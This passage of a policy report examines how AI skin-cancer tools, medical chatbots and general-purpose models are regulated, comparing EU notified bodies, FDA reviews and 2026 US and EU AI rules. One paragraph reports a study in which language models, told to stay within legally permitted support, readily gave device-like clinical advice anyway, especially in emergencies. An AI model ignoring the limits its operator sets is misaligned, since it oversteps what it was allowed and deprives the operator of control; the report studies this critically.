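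DERM Zero, which Skin Analytics (2026) launched in June, also has class III clearance but works on an ordinary phone without a dermatoscope. *DERM Zero enables clinical grade skin check on smartphone* (O'Shea, 2026) describes it as a tool for primary care. The company says DERM Zero makes the same decisions as DERM does in the NHS. The hospital results cannot support this claim, because DERM's rules for use excluded photographs taken without a dermatoscope. In the earlier experiment with two pictures of each lesion, one network missed far more melanomas in ordinary close-ups than in dermatoscope pictures. DERM Zero may well have solved this problem, but showing that requires separate tests, preferably with photographs taken by its intended users.

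### DermaSensor and the FDA

DermaSensor shines white light into a lesion and analyses the light that scatters back. Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc* (2024) reproduces the FDA's summary of its decision, which gives far more detail than the public usually gets about a European device. The FDA authorised DermaSensor to help doctors who aren't dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient aged 40 or over. The doctor must already find the lesion suspicious and must not rely on the device alone.

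The main study took place in 22 primary care practices in the United States and Australia. The researchers had all 1,579 lesions biopsied, which removes the doubt about undiagnosed cancers that weakens most of the app studies. This table compares the device with the doctors who examined the same lesions.

| | DermaSensor | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (224 cancers and severely atypical moles) | 95.5% | 83.0% |
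| Specificity (1,355 other lesions) | 20.7% | 54.2% |
| Specificity if both had a sensitivity of 95.5% | 20.7% | 9.0% |

Sensitivity and specificity add up to 137% for the doctors and 116% for the device. But the device uses a much more cautious cut-off, and the last row suggests that it is somewhat better than the doctors at telling the lesions apart. The FDA accepted the false alarms because a missed cancer is worse and a doctor makes the final decision. Its formal requirement for specificity was low, since sensitivity and specificity only had to add up to more than 100%.

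The 95.5% mostly reflects two less dangerous cancers. The device flagged 24 of 29 confirmed melanomas (83%, with a margin of error from 64% to 94%). Its negative results were also unreliable. When doctors scanned the same lesion twice, a negative result on one scan matched the other only 46% of the time. The FDA considered this acceptable alongside the other results and had it put on the label. In the 2015 SkinVision study, by contrast, the researchers excluded moles with conflicting ratings.

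The study included 12 melanomas or severely atypical moles on skin types IV to VI. DermaSensor flagged ten and the doctors eight, which the FDA took as a sign of a "margin of safety". That reading is generous, because the difference is only two lesions and ten out of 12 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 52% to 98%. In the training data, only 11 of 1,067 patients had a recorded skin type of V or VI, and a third had no recorded type.

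The label warns that there is less evidence on melanoma in these patients, and tells doctors to base referrals for suspicious pigmented lesions mainly on their own concern. The FDA also required further testing after sale in groups that had few melanomas in the original studies, The Hospitalist reported. BiotechHunter's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study* lists a study of 396 people at two sites, due to finish its main data collection in April 2027. Even if all 396 had skin types IV to VI, the rate in the first study would give only about 17 more such lesions, while measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points would take about 139.

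### What a notified body checks

In Europe, the maker chooses a notified body, signs a contract and pays its fees. Auditors visit the company to examine its quality system, meaning its procedures for recording design decisions, controlling software versions and handling complaints. Other staff read the technical file for every class III product and for a sample of products in the middle classes. They ask questions and may demand more tests before issuing a certificate, which currently lasts up to five years. Britain has a similar system, under which the company SGS reviewed DERM's quality system and technical file in 2022.

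The law lets a notified body test a product itself or tell the maker to test it. For software, the body usually relies on the maker's results rather than running the model on photographs of its own. The FDA's decision on DermaSensor also rested on the company's studies. What either kind of reviewer could have learned about the skin apps therefore depends mostly on what was in the makers' files.

| Failure | Could an outside reader find it? | What would bring it to light |
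|---|---|---|
| No study of the app being sold | Yes | Any serious review |
| Tests on pigmented moles, but users check other lesions too | Yes | Comparing the tests with the stated purpose |
| Almost no patients with dark skin | Yes, if the file gives skin types | Compulsory results by skin type |
| Failed or conflicting photographs left out | Only if the maker mentions them | A duty to account for every photograph |
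| Experts' labels that miss cancers on dark skin | In part: the method is visible, but the errors are not | Biopsies |
| Reliance on ink or rulers | Probably not | Testing the same lesions with and without them |
| An update that is worse for one group | Only if the maker repeats the group tests | Separate results for each version |
| Invented results | Rarely | A test on photographs the maker has never seen |

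A competent reader would thus have stopped the worst apps, such as one with no evidence. For most of the others, the reader would have had to ask for data that the rules did not require. A reviewer can also find a gap in the evidence without being able to fill it. When the FDA noticed how few melanomas on dark skin DermaSensor's maker had tested, the result was a warning and another study, because the missing cases did not exist.

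Even under outside review, risk classes are less consistent than one might expect. SkinVision (2025) announced that its app had gained a class IIa certificate under the Medical Device Regulation, so the best-known of the formerly self-declared apps has now been through a notified body. The company called this Europe's "top medical certification", although two classes are higher. DermaSensor has a European certificate in class IIb, and DERM is in class III. The products' different stated purposes can justify different classes, but SkinVision, which people use at home with no doctor present, is in the lowest class of the three.

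### Why a certificate can mislead

Critics of notified bodies often cite the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its file. Hundreds of thousands of women received the implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It did not test the implants or check the purchase records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little medical-grade gel. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act on signs of a problem. A French appeal court later found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

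The Medical Device Regulation now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. That would help against another PIP, where auditors could have found the silicone, but a software company could leave bad results out of a study, or quietly test 20 versions and report the best one, and an auditor visiting the office would see nothing unusual. Software is much easier to test than implants, though, because every copy is the same. A public laboratory could keep a private set of photographs of biopsied lesions and run each new version on them in an afternoon. The photographs would have to suit the product, and DermaSensor would need new scans of patients instead.

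Because makers pay the notified bodies that assess them, a body with a reputation for being difficult may lose customers to an easier one. EU law limits this by forbidding makers to apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and by having national authorities supervise the bodies. Losing its authorisation would cost a notified body far more than losing one client, so corruption is probably rare. The pressure is more likely to affect close decisions, such as whether 12 melanomas are enough. Outsiders can rarely check those decisions because the files are confidential. Makers of class III devices must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, but makers of ordinary class IIa apps such as SkinVision need not.

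Notified bodies also have limited capacity. MedTech Dive reports that the EU had authorised 51 of them by October 2025. The Commission counted roughly 80 under the old rules in 2012. The number alone does not measure capacity, since one large body can do more work than several small ones. But only some have staff who can judge a study of an image classifier. The Commission's reform would also have notified bodies prioritise breakthrough devices and devices for rare diseases, so an ordinary mole app might wait longer.

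### What waiting costs

Review also delays patients' access to good products. The FDA took just over 11 months to decide on DermaSensor. In the first of three studies in which doctors looked at images, they referred 91.4% of cancers when they saw the device's result and 82.0% when they didn't. For every 1,000 skin cancers that such doctors assessed during those 11 months, the device might have led to about 94 more referrals. It would also have added about 118 needless referrals for every 1,000 harmless lesions.

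Many places have too few dermatologists to offer people a prompt appointment instead of an app. NICE cites a 2021 report that found 159 full-time vacancies for consultant dermatologists in England and at least ten NHS trusts with no consultant dermatologists. NHS England says 120,000 people referred urgently in 2023/24 waited more than 28 days to have skin cancer diagnosed or ruled out.

The FDA used the access argument when it relaxed its rules for tools that help dermatologists. The Federal Register order *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) moved them from class III to class II, the middle US risk class, so that more companies would develop them. Most members of the FDA's advisory panel had thought there was too little information to set suitable rules for the tools in class II. But strict review had not guaranteed a useful product.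 MelaFind went through the most demanding US route and left the market partly because its specificity was only 10%, according to *Learnings from the First AI-enabled Skin Cancer Device*.

The harm from delaying a product depends on how good the product is. A year's delay for an app like the one that missed every melanoma in the Northwestern test would protect people. A better objection is that most of the reviewed tools do not reach those with the least access to care. DERM requires a referral and a trained photographer, and DermaSensor requires a doctor. Someone who can't get an appointment can still only use a phone app, and SkinVision's is the only product discussed here that people use at home and that has a notified body's certificate.

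### Independence and evidence requirements

DERM's history makes it possible to separate the effects of outside review from those of good evidence, because NHS services were already producing data on its accuracy in April 2020, two years before SGS reviewed it. Those data were useful because the hospitals using the software also made the final diagnoses. Much of DERM's advantage over consumer apps therefore comes from where doctors use it and what its maker measured there, and a self-declared product could have the same advantage.

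The FDA's 2026 order shows that a regulator can ask for better evidence while making the review lighter. A maker must now show a sensitivity of at least 90% for the lesions most likely to spread, or give a clinical reason for a lower figure. It must also show that doctors are more accurate with the device than without it, and analyse results by age, body site and skin type. The label has to describe the people in the training data and name any groups for whom the device may work less well. The maker also has to collect data after sale unless the FDA decides the earlier evidence is enough.

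The EU could require the same evidence from makers that certify themselves. This would have exposed most of the early apps' failures, as long as the makers were honest and had to publish the results.

Independent review adds someone outside the company who can refuse to approve the product. Every requirement leaves room for judgement, including the FDA's exception to the 90% rule, and a company that judges its own excuse will usually accept it. DermaSensor's maker probably would not have volunteered a label telling doctors to rely mainly on their own concern for some patients with darker skin. An outside reviewer can also insist on a narrower purpose and block a bad update. Only an outside reviewer is likely to catch a dishonest company, and only if the reviewer tests the product.

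If regulators could improve only the evidence requirements or independent review, they should improve the evidence requirements, because a notified body can only hold a maker to what the rules require. SkinVision has had an outside reviewer since 2025, but EU law sets no minimum sensitivity for its app and does not require separate results for each skin type. Users with dark skin now know that someone outside the company has assessed the app, but they have no right to see what the file contains about skin like theirs.

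## General-purpose chatbots as skin checkers

Someone worried about a mole can send a photograph of it to ChatGPT, Gemini or another general chatbot instead of using a skin-checking app, ask what it shows, and get a list of possible conditions with some advice about seeing a doctor. Even the early skin apps had to have a class I file, and a company that launched one in the EU today would need a notified body, because Rule 11 puts software that rates moles in class IIb or III. But the chatbot's maker has not stated that its product is for checking skin, so the chatbot has no risk class, and therefore no clinical evaluation or declaration of conformity.

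### How many people ask chatbots about their health

About a third of American adults use AI chatbots for health reasons. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, the decision that skin-checking apps are supposed to inform. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026) that ended in early March, 32% had asked AI for health advice in the past year. In a later KFF poll, monthly use was 29%, up from about 17% two years earlier.

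More than 300 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health each week, up from 230 million in January, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). Neither the polls nor OpenAI counted photographs of moles, but if one in 1,000 of those users sent one, that would be 300,000 people a week.

Chatbot users also differ from the patients in most app studies. In Pew's survey, 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, compared with 17% of adults aged 65 and over. Melanoma is rarer in young people, so a larger share of alarms will be false. Use was also higher among Asian (56%), Hispanic (39%) and Black adults (35%) than among white adults (29%). Ethnicity is only a rough guide to skin colour, but a chatbot that did badly on dark skin would probably fail a larger share of its users than a skin app tested on pale Europeans.

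### Tests on photographs of skin

Researchers have tested general models on skin images since the models could first accept pictures, with erratic results. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) gave 200 dermatoscope images to GPT-4, which identified 21 of the 40 melanomas. In *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in distinguishing melanoma from nevi* (Boostani, Lallas and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o caught 96.5% of melanomas in dermatoscope images but often mistook harmless moles for melanoma. Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to make the opposite error, mistaking melanomas for harmless moles. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology*, the newer models ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did only moderately well at detecting and subtyping basal cell carcinoma, with best accuracies of roughly 50% to 75%.

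Two tests from 2026 give results by skin tone. In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the three most likely diagnoses for each of the 656 photographs in Diverse Dermatology Images, the Stanford set of biopsied lesions on which older research models had failed. ChatGPT put the right diagnosis first for 23% of photographs and somewhere on its list for 45%. The figures for Gemini were 32% and 54%.

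Bhagwat and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the three diagnoses was a cancer, which the table treats as a high-risk result. As before, guessing would give a sensitivity and specificity that add up to about 100.

| Model | Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (*Beyond the Surface*) | 200, dermatoscope | 52.5% | 68.8% | 121 |
| GPT-5.2 (Frederickson and colleagues, described below) | 460, dermatoscope | 56.5% | 55.2% | 112 |
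| ChatGPT 5.2 (Bhagwat and colleagues) | 656, ordinary photographs | 67.3% | 42.5% | 110 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Bhagwat and colleagues) | 656, ordinary photographs | 81.3% | 22.9% | 104 |

The order of the totals does not mean that the models got worse. GPT-4's test included 80 common moles, which are easier to recognize as harmless, and used doctors' diagnoses rather than biopsies to score its answers. Gemini's total of 104 is close enough to 100 that the difference could be due to chance.

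The two lowest totals may also be unfair to the models. A careful doctor might list melanoma as the third possibility for a mole that is probably harmless, and the scoring would count that as a false alarm. Even DERM and DermaSensor had a specificity of only about 21% on biopsied lesions like those in the Stanford set, but they flagged about 95% of the lesions they were meant to catch, far more than either chatbot did.

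Both chatbots did worse on cancers in dark skin than in light skin. Bhagwat and colleagues gave each answer three points if the right diagnosis came first, two or one if it came lower on the list, and none if it was missing. ChatGPT averaged 1.37 points for cancers on the lightest skin (types I and II) and 0.69 on the darkest (types V and VI). Gemini averaged 2.10 and 0.65. The published figures imply that Gemini's list left out the right cancer for at least 28 of the 48 cancers on the darkest skin and at most 14 of the 49 on the lightest. Some of those lists will have named a different cancer, which would still have given the user a reason to see a doctor.

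Stating the patient's skin type in the question did not significantly improve either model's accuracy. When the researchers stated a skin type far from the patient's own, ChatGPT dropped the correct cancer from its list for ten photographs and added it for two. Twelve changes are weak evidence, but a skin app that takes only a photograph cannot be misled by a wrongly stated skin type.

Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, reached a different conclusion about skin colour. They took 460 lesions from a public collection, 92 from each of five skin-tone groups, and asked GPT-5.2 whether each was malignant. They report broadly consistent performance, with no systematic decline on darker skin.

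GPT-5.2's performance did not decline on darker skin, but it varied widely between skin tones. Converted into counts, the figures for dermatoscope images show that the model recognised 70 of 86 malignant lesions (81%) in the two darkest groups and 60 of 144 (42%) in the three lighter ones. Frederickson and colleagues found no significant difference because they compared the groups by F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. The gap in sensitivity alone is far too large to be due to chance. Sensitivity and specificity add up to about 131 percentage points for the darker groups and 101 for the lighter ones. Guessing would give 100, so the model did hardly better than that on lighter skin.

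These results don't establish that GPT-5.2 is better on dark skin. The collection had only six lesions from the darkest of its original six classes, so the "darkest" group was mostly people with somewhat lighter skin. The images came from dermatoscopes, which people at home don't have. The two studies also tested different tasks, one identifying the disease and the other judging whether the lesion was malignant. Patel Housley and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-4o did better on lighter skin, but they used 324 of the same Stanford photographs as Bhagwat and colleagues. The evidence still points to lower accuracy on ordinary photographs of very dark skin.

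### Replaced models and changing questions

Newer models have replaced all the models in these tests. Bhagwat and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers in February 2026 and published in August. By July, OpenAI had moved its free users to GPT-5.5 Instant and its paying users to GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models may be much better at recognising skin cancer, since general models have improved quickly at most things. But nobody is required to test this before release, and running and publishing a test takes about as long as a model stays in use.

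A certified mole app has a fixed task and a cut-off set by its maker, whereas a chatbot's cut-off depends partly on the question. When Frederickson and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether lesions were malignant, its answers counted as correct for 57% of the malignant ones. When they asked the same model for three possible diagnoses from the same images, the figure was 87%. Somebody who asks "could this be anything serious?" may therefore get a different answer from somebody who asks "this is just a mole, isn't it?", and no study could test every wording.

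Bhagwat and colleagues began each request by telling the chatbot that it was a dermatology diagnostic assistant, which most users don't do. All 5,248 requests produced a list of diagnoses. The researchers removed any warnings and disclaimers from the responses before scoring and did not keep the originals, so the study can't show how often the chatbots also advised seeing a doctor.

### Testing a model without its users

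The best evidence on what people do with a chatbot's advice comes from a randomised study led by the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what the person in the scenario should do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. Some participants had the help of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they liked.

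On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. These users did no better than the control group on either measure.

The models lost most of their advantage in conversation with users. A model tested alone receives the whole scenario, including every relevant symptom, whereas a member of the public has to decide what to mention. According to Nature Asia's (2026) summary of the paper, the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or wrong information. The models also sometimes gave misleading answers, and users then had to judge which of several suggestions to believe.

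To have a mole checked, the user must first photograph the right one. Suppose, for illustration, that a model recognises 90% of melanomas in clear photographs, 80% of users with a melanoma send a clear photograph of it, and 75% of those warned make an appointment. Only 54% of the melanomas would then reach a doctor through the chatbot (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75). Raising the model's sensitivity to 95% would increase that to 57%, while persuading every warned user to make an appointment would increase it to 72%. A test of the model alone measures only its sensitivity, not how many users send a clear photograph or act on a warning.

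Conversation could also help, because a chatbot can ask whether the mole has changed or request a sharper picture. Tests that use a single photograph don't allow this. SkinVision's results improved considerably when its developers added questions about symptoms. Missing context was one of the problems in the Oxford study, and OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for it.

Another objection to that study is that its models are old and its participants were not really ill. People may describe their own bleeding mole more carefully than somebody else's headache. The exact percentages probably don't apply to today's chatbots. But Bean and colleagues also found that standard benchmarks and simulated conversations failed to predict how real people would fare, so better benchmark scores are not enough to show that newer models have solved the problem. Showing that would take another study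 with human participants, preferably sending photographs from their own phones.

### What the law makes of a disclaimer

Whether EU and British device law covers a product depends on the maker's stated purpose, so a general chatbot whose maker claims no medical use is normally exempt, however many people use it to check moles. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review from October 2026, reports that the public increasingly uses these models for clinical decisions, although their makers say nobody should.

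Unlike the general chatbot, a mole checker that a company builds on the same model is a medical device and needs outside review if the company advertises it for checking moles. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) discusses health applications of this kind, some of which were already on sale. A user could still get an unreviewed answer by pasting the same photograph into the general chatbot.

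Stephen Gilbert's research group in Dresden argues that language-model applications with a medical purpose need approval as medical devices. Its review *A future role for health applications of large language models* calls on regulators to enforce existing safety standards. The need for approval is hard to dispute for a product that a company sells as a symptom checker, but less clear for an assistant that also writes emails and plans holidays, because regulators would first have to decide that the company intends the medical use.

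A disclaimer might carry more weight if the model reliably kept to it. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested two popular language models by telling them to give only the kind of support that American law allows without authorisation, then asking them clinical questions. The models readily gave device-like advice anyway. According to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, they did so most often in simulated emergencies.

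The experiment simulated clinicians rather than patients with moles, and the models are long out of date. Newer ones probably follow instructions better. Device-like advice also doesn't automatically make a chatbot a device, because its legal status depends on intention. But a chatbot's maker can't prevent it from rating moles by leaving out the code for it, as a skin app's maker can. The maker can only instruct or train the model not to, and then has to test whether that worked.

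### American law and the FDA's 2026 guidance

American law gives the regulator more freedom to disregard a disclaimer. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), a Petrie-Flom Center article by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, notes that the FDA can infer intended use from any relevant source, including a product's design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. They argue that a company intends its chatbot to be used for diagnosis if it knows people seek diagnoses from it and builds in no barrier.

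Their reading of the FDA's powers is sound, but a maker's knowledge of how people use its product can't be enough on its own. Search engine companies also know that people look up their symptoms, and phone makers know that people photograph their moles. The argument is stronger when the maker has trained the product to answer medical questions and advertises how well it does so.

The FDA issued two non-binding guidance documents on related cases in January 2026. One of them, *General Wellness* (2026), explains which low-risk products the agency leaves alone, such as software that tracks sleep or encourages exercise. A wellness product may suggest that a professional evaluation could be helpful, but it may not name a specific disease when it does. A chatbot that tells someone their mole might be melanoma names a specific disease, so it is not a wellness product under this guidance.

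FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers software that advises professionals. Such software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It is not intended to analyse medical images or certain kinds of signal.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision rather than a patient's.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation.

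A chatbot that judges a user's mole fails at least the first and third conditions. Under the guidance, any picture that software analyses for a medical purpose is a medical image, even if it was taken for another reason, so a holiday snapshot qualifies. The guidance's examples of devices include software that identifies whether a skin lesion is malignant and software that ranks possible diagnoses from how an abnormality looks in an image. Bhagwat and colleagues got almost exactly this kind of ranking from ChatGPT and Gemini.

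The two documents rule out both obvious exemptions, but they don't make a general chatbot a device. Under both, the status of software depends on what it is intended to do, so a company that disclaims diagnosis can say its chatbot was never intended to judge moles. The FDA has not challenged that claim so far. Nixon Peabody's *For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (2026) reports that the agency's commissioner promised a new framework for AI that would give developers more predictability.

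### ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI announced a version of its chatbot for health. Users could connect their medical records and fitness apps, upload photographs, and ask about test results or prepare for appointments. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and is designed to support medical care, not replace it. In the fine print quoted in Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions*, OpenAI denies that the product is a device, using nearly the same words as the American legal definition of one.

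OpenAI first offered the product to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. It gave no reason for leaving those countries out, and privacy law may have mattered as much as device law. Europeans could still send a photograph to ordinary ChatGPT.

The health space did not stay fully separate. People with access to it had more than 70% of their health conversations outside it, because the questions came up while they were talking about something else. When OpenAI opened the feature to American adults in July, it let them use their connected health data in any conversation. This is more convenient, but it also shows how hard it would be to attach a medical purpose, and the duties that go with it, to only one part of a general assistant.

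In its July announcement, OpenAI repeats that ChatGPT supports professional care and does not replace it, but also advertises "meaningful gains in recognizing when urgent care may be needed". If OpenAI made the same claim for a product on the European market, a regulator could reasonably treat sorting patients by urgency as part of the product's intended purpose, despite the disclaimer.

To test the product, the company had hundreds of physicians help write realistic health scenarios and the criteria for a good answer. Physicians also tried out the health features extensively before release. This is more testing than the makers of many class I skin apps could show. But neither announcement reports the product's sensitivity for melanoma or any results by skin tone, and no outside body was required to request these figures.

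The Petrie-Flom article notes that most health chatbots, including Amazon's Health AI, have ties to a regulated insurer or care provider. A care provider could at least learn what happened to a patient after the chat, which the maker of a general chatbot rarely does.

### Certifying every answer, or refusing to give one

AI companies can reply that nobody could certify a general assistant for every medical question. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* explains part of the difficulty. EU device law requires a maker to define, estimate and reduce a product's risks, which is hard for a model with such general abilities, even one adapted to a single medical task.

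Estimating a chatbot's sensitivity for each of the 288 skin conditions that DermAssist covered, in each of three skin-colour groups, would take about 120,000 confirmed cases, at 139 per estimate. That total covers only skin conditions and one version of the model.

Regulators could certify a chatbot for some uses without certifying it for all of them. The FDA's policy for products with several functions already lets it assess the medical function without reviewing the rest. Melanoma is common enough, and dangerous enough when missed, to justify testing a chatbot on photographs of moles even if nobody tests it on rare rashes. Alternatively, the maker could train the chatbot not to rate moles.

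Refusing also has drawbacks. In KFF's March poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health said that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. That second share rose to 38% among users under 30. If a chatbot refused to check these people's skin, some would try a skin app instead, possibly the one that missed all 20 melanomas in the Northwestern test.

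But a larger group, 41%, said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The groups overlap, but many of these people could presumably have got an appointment, and for them a false all-clear may replace a visit to a doctor. KFF found that 58% of those who had asked about physical health later saw a professional, but nobody knows how many of the rest needed to.

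A chatbot that declines to judge a mole can still describe the changes that should worry someone, explain how soon to get them checked, and help find a cheap clinic. On the Stanford photographs, Gemini 3.1 Pro listed a cancer for 77% of the harmless lesions, so telling every user to show the mole to a doctor would have caused few extra alarms and missed no cancers. With the ordinary moles that most people photograph, a good model might recognise far more as harmless, and sending every user to a doctor would then waste many appointments. A maker that wants its chatbot to reassure those users could first test it on their photographs.

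## Which parts of conformity assessment carry over to general-purpose models

Some parts of conformity assessment still work for general-purpose models, but others work only for one use at a time. An outside laboratory could test a chatbot on photographs of moles and publish how often it was right. But the same model also writes software, summarises contracts and answers questions about chemistry, and no single test covers all of that. A certificate issued without regard to this difference could mislead people more than the CE mark on a skin app did.

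### What to test, and on whom

A skin-checking app is easy to define as an object of assessment because one set of weights and one cut-off determine every rating. A chatbot's answer also depends on the company's standing instructions to the model, on filters that block some questions and answers, on whether the model can search the web, and on software that sends some questions to a cheaper model. The company can change any of these without retraining anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this configuration drift and warns that an audit can be right about the set-up it covered but misleading about the one people use. Five settings with two options each make 32 different products out of one model. An assessor can still specify the object of assessment, but only by listing the whole configuration.

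The apps' risk class depended on their stated purpose, so makers could lower the class by wording that purpose carefully. A general-purpose model has no single purpose from which to derive a class. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require developers of the largest models to publish each model's intended uses, but their duties depend on computing power and company revenue, so stating the use as "general assistance" would not change them. The stated purpose therefore helps to classify only products that somebody builds on a model for a particular use.

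The apps' accuracy figures did not carry over to people with different skin, phones or lesions, and a chatbot's figures won't either. An assessor can test one task, such as rating moles, by recruiting people and reporting the results for each group, but can't draw a sample that represents the whole model's use, because nobody has a complete list of the tasks or knows how common each one is. The Illinois law requires developers to list the languages a model supports, but not to report how well it works in any of them.

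### What counts as a right answer

Researchers could check the apps' results against a biopsy. Some of a general-purpose model's tasks have an equally good reference standard. A sum has a correct answer, and a computer can check a formal proof. But competent advisers may disagree about whether somebody should take a job or what a vague contract clause means, and it may take years to find out who was right.

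Where no independent check exists, an assessor can measure only how often the model agrees with a panel of experts. This was also the weaker kind of evidence in the skin-app studies, where it could hide cancers that the panel missed. A certificate should therefore give an accuracy figure only for questions with an independent check. For the rest, it could report whose opinion the model matched and how often the experts agreed with one another.

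### Assessors and marks

Outside reviewers caught gaps in the evidence for skin products, though they could not demand more than the rules required. Outside review should work for general-purpose models too, if assessors have enough access. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access of ordinary users, and that companies often updated their systems without giving evaluators a chance to reassess them. The FDA could refuse to authorise DermaSensor until it had the data it wanted, but evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill cannot require it to provide anything.

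The CE mark did not show users how accurate an app was or for whom. A single mark on a general-purpose model would be worse, because a company might earn it for good safeguards against helping people build weapons, and a user with a mole might take it as a sign that the model is good at recognising melanoma.

Certificates for management systems can cause similar confusion. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) tries out self-certification on software that recognises emotions in faces. It points out that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, does not show that any particular system complies with the AI Act.

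### After release

Monitoring carries over to general-purpose models better for misuse than for accuracy. Makers of skin apps seldom heard about the melanomas their apps missed. A chatbot's developer usually sees much more, because the conversations pass through its servers. It can count attempts to get round its safeguards, or notice that the model is suddenly refusing fewer requests. But it still doesn't learn that a user the chatbot reassured had a melanoma removed a year later. Monitoring hardly works at all for models whose weights anyone can download, because those conversations take place on other people's computers.

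Updating a skin app makes it a different test, and chatbot makers may replace the whole model several times a year. No company could list all those changes in advance, as a predetermined change control plan requires. But a company could agree with an outside assessor on tests that every new version must pass before release, whatever has changed.

### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which don't require a CE mark, notified body or declaration of conformity. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), all providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks to fundamental rights and risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

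Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to a small number of providers, according to the European Commission. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes, but the duties are mandatory. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement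 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

The code also calls for independent outside evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can do without them if it can't appoint anyone suitably qualified, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similar benchmark scores count towards that judgement, but D'Amour and colleagues found that models with almost identical scores can perform differently on unfamiliar pictures.

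Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Developers must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Neither state requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but Illinois will require one every year from 2028.

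The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million in all three states, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Illinois counts developers as large once their revenue exceeds $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, the maximum fine is about 0.2% of revenue, compared with 3% in the EU.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, they agreed that each company would hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors may therefore start a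 month before the standards are in place, and they have no deadline for finishing.

| Rules | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What the public sees | Claims about a population or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | EU lawmakers, with details in a code by outside experts | AI Office, plus outside evaluators for the most advanced models, with exemptions | A summary of the training content | No accuracy figures |
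| California and New York | Each company, on topics the law lists | State officials | The framework and a report on each model | No accuracy figures |
| Illinois | Each company, on topics the law lists | State officials and, from 2028, an independent auditor | The framework, a report on each model and a redacted audit report | Intended uses and languages, but no accuracy figures |
| White House Accord | Each company | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its board | A roadmap for safety controls | None |

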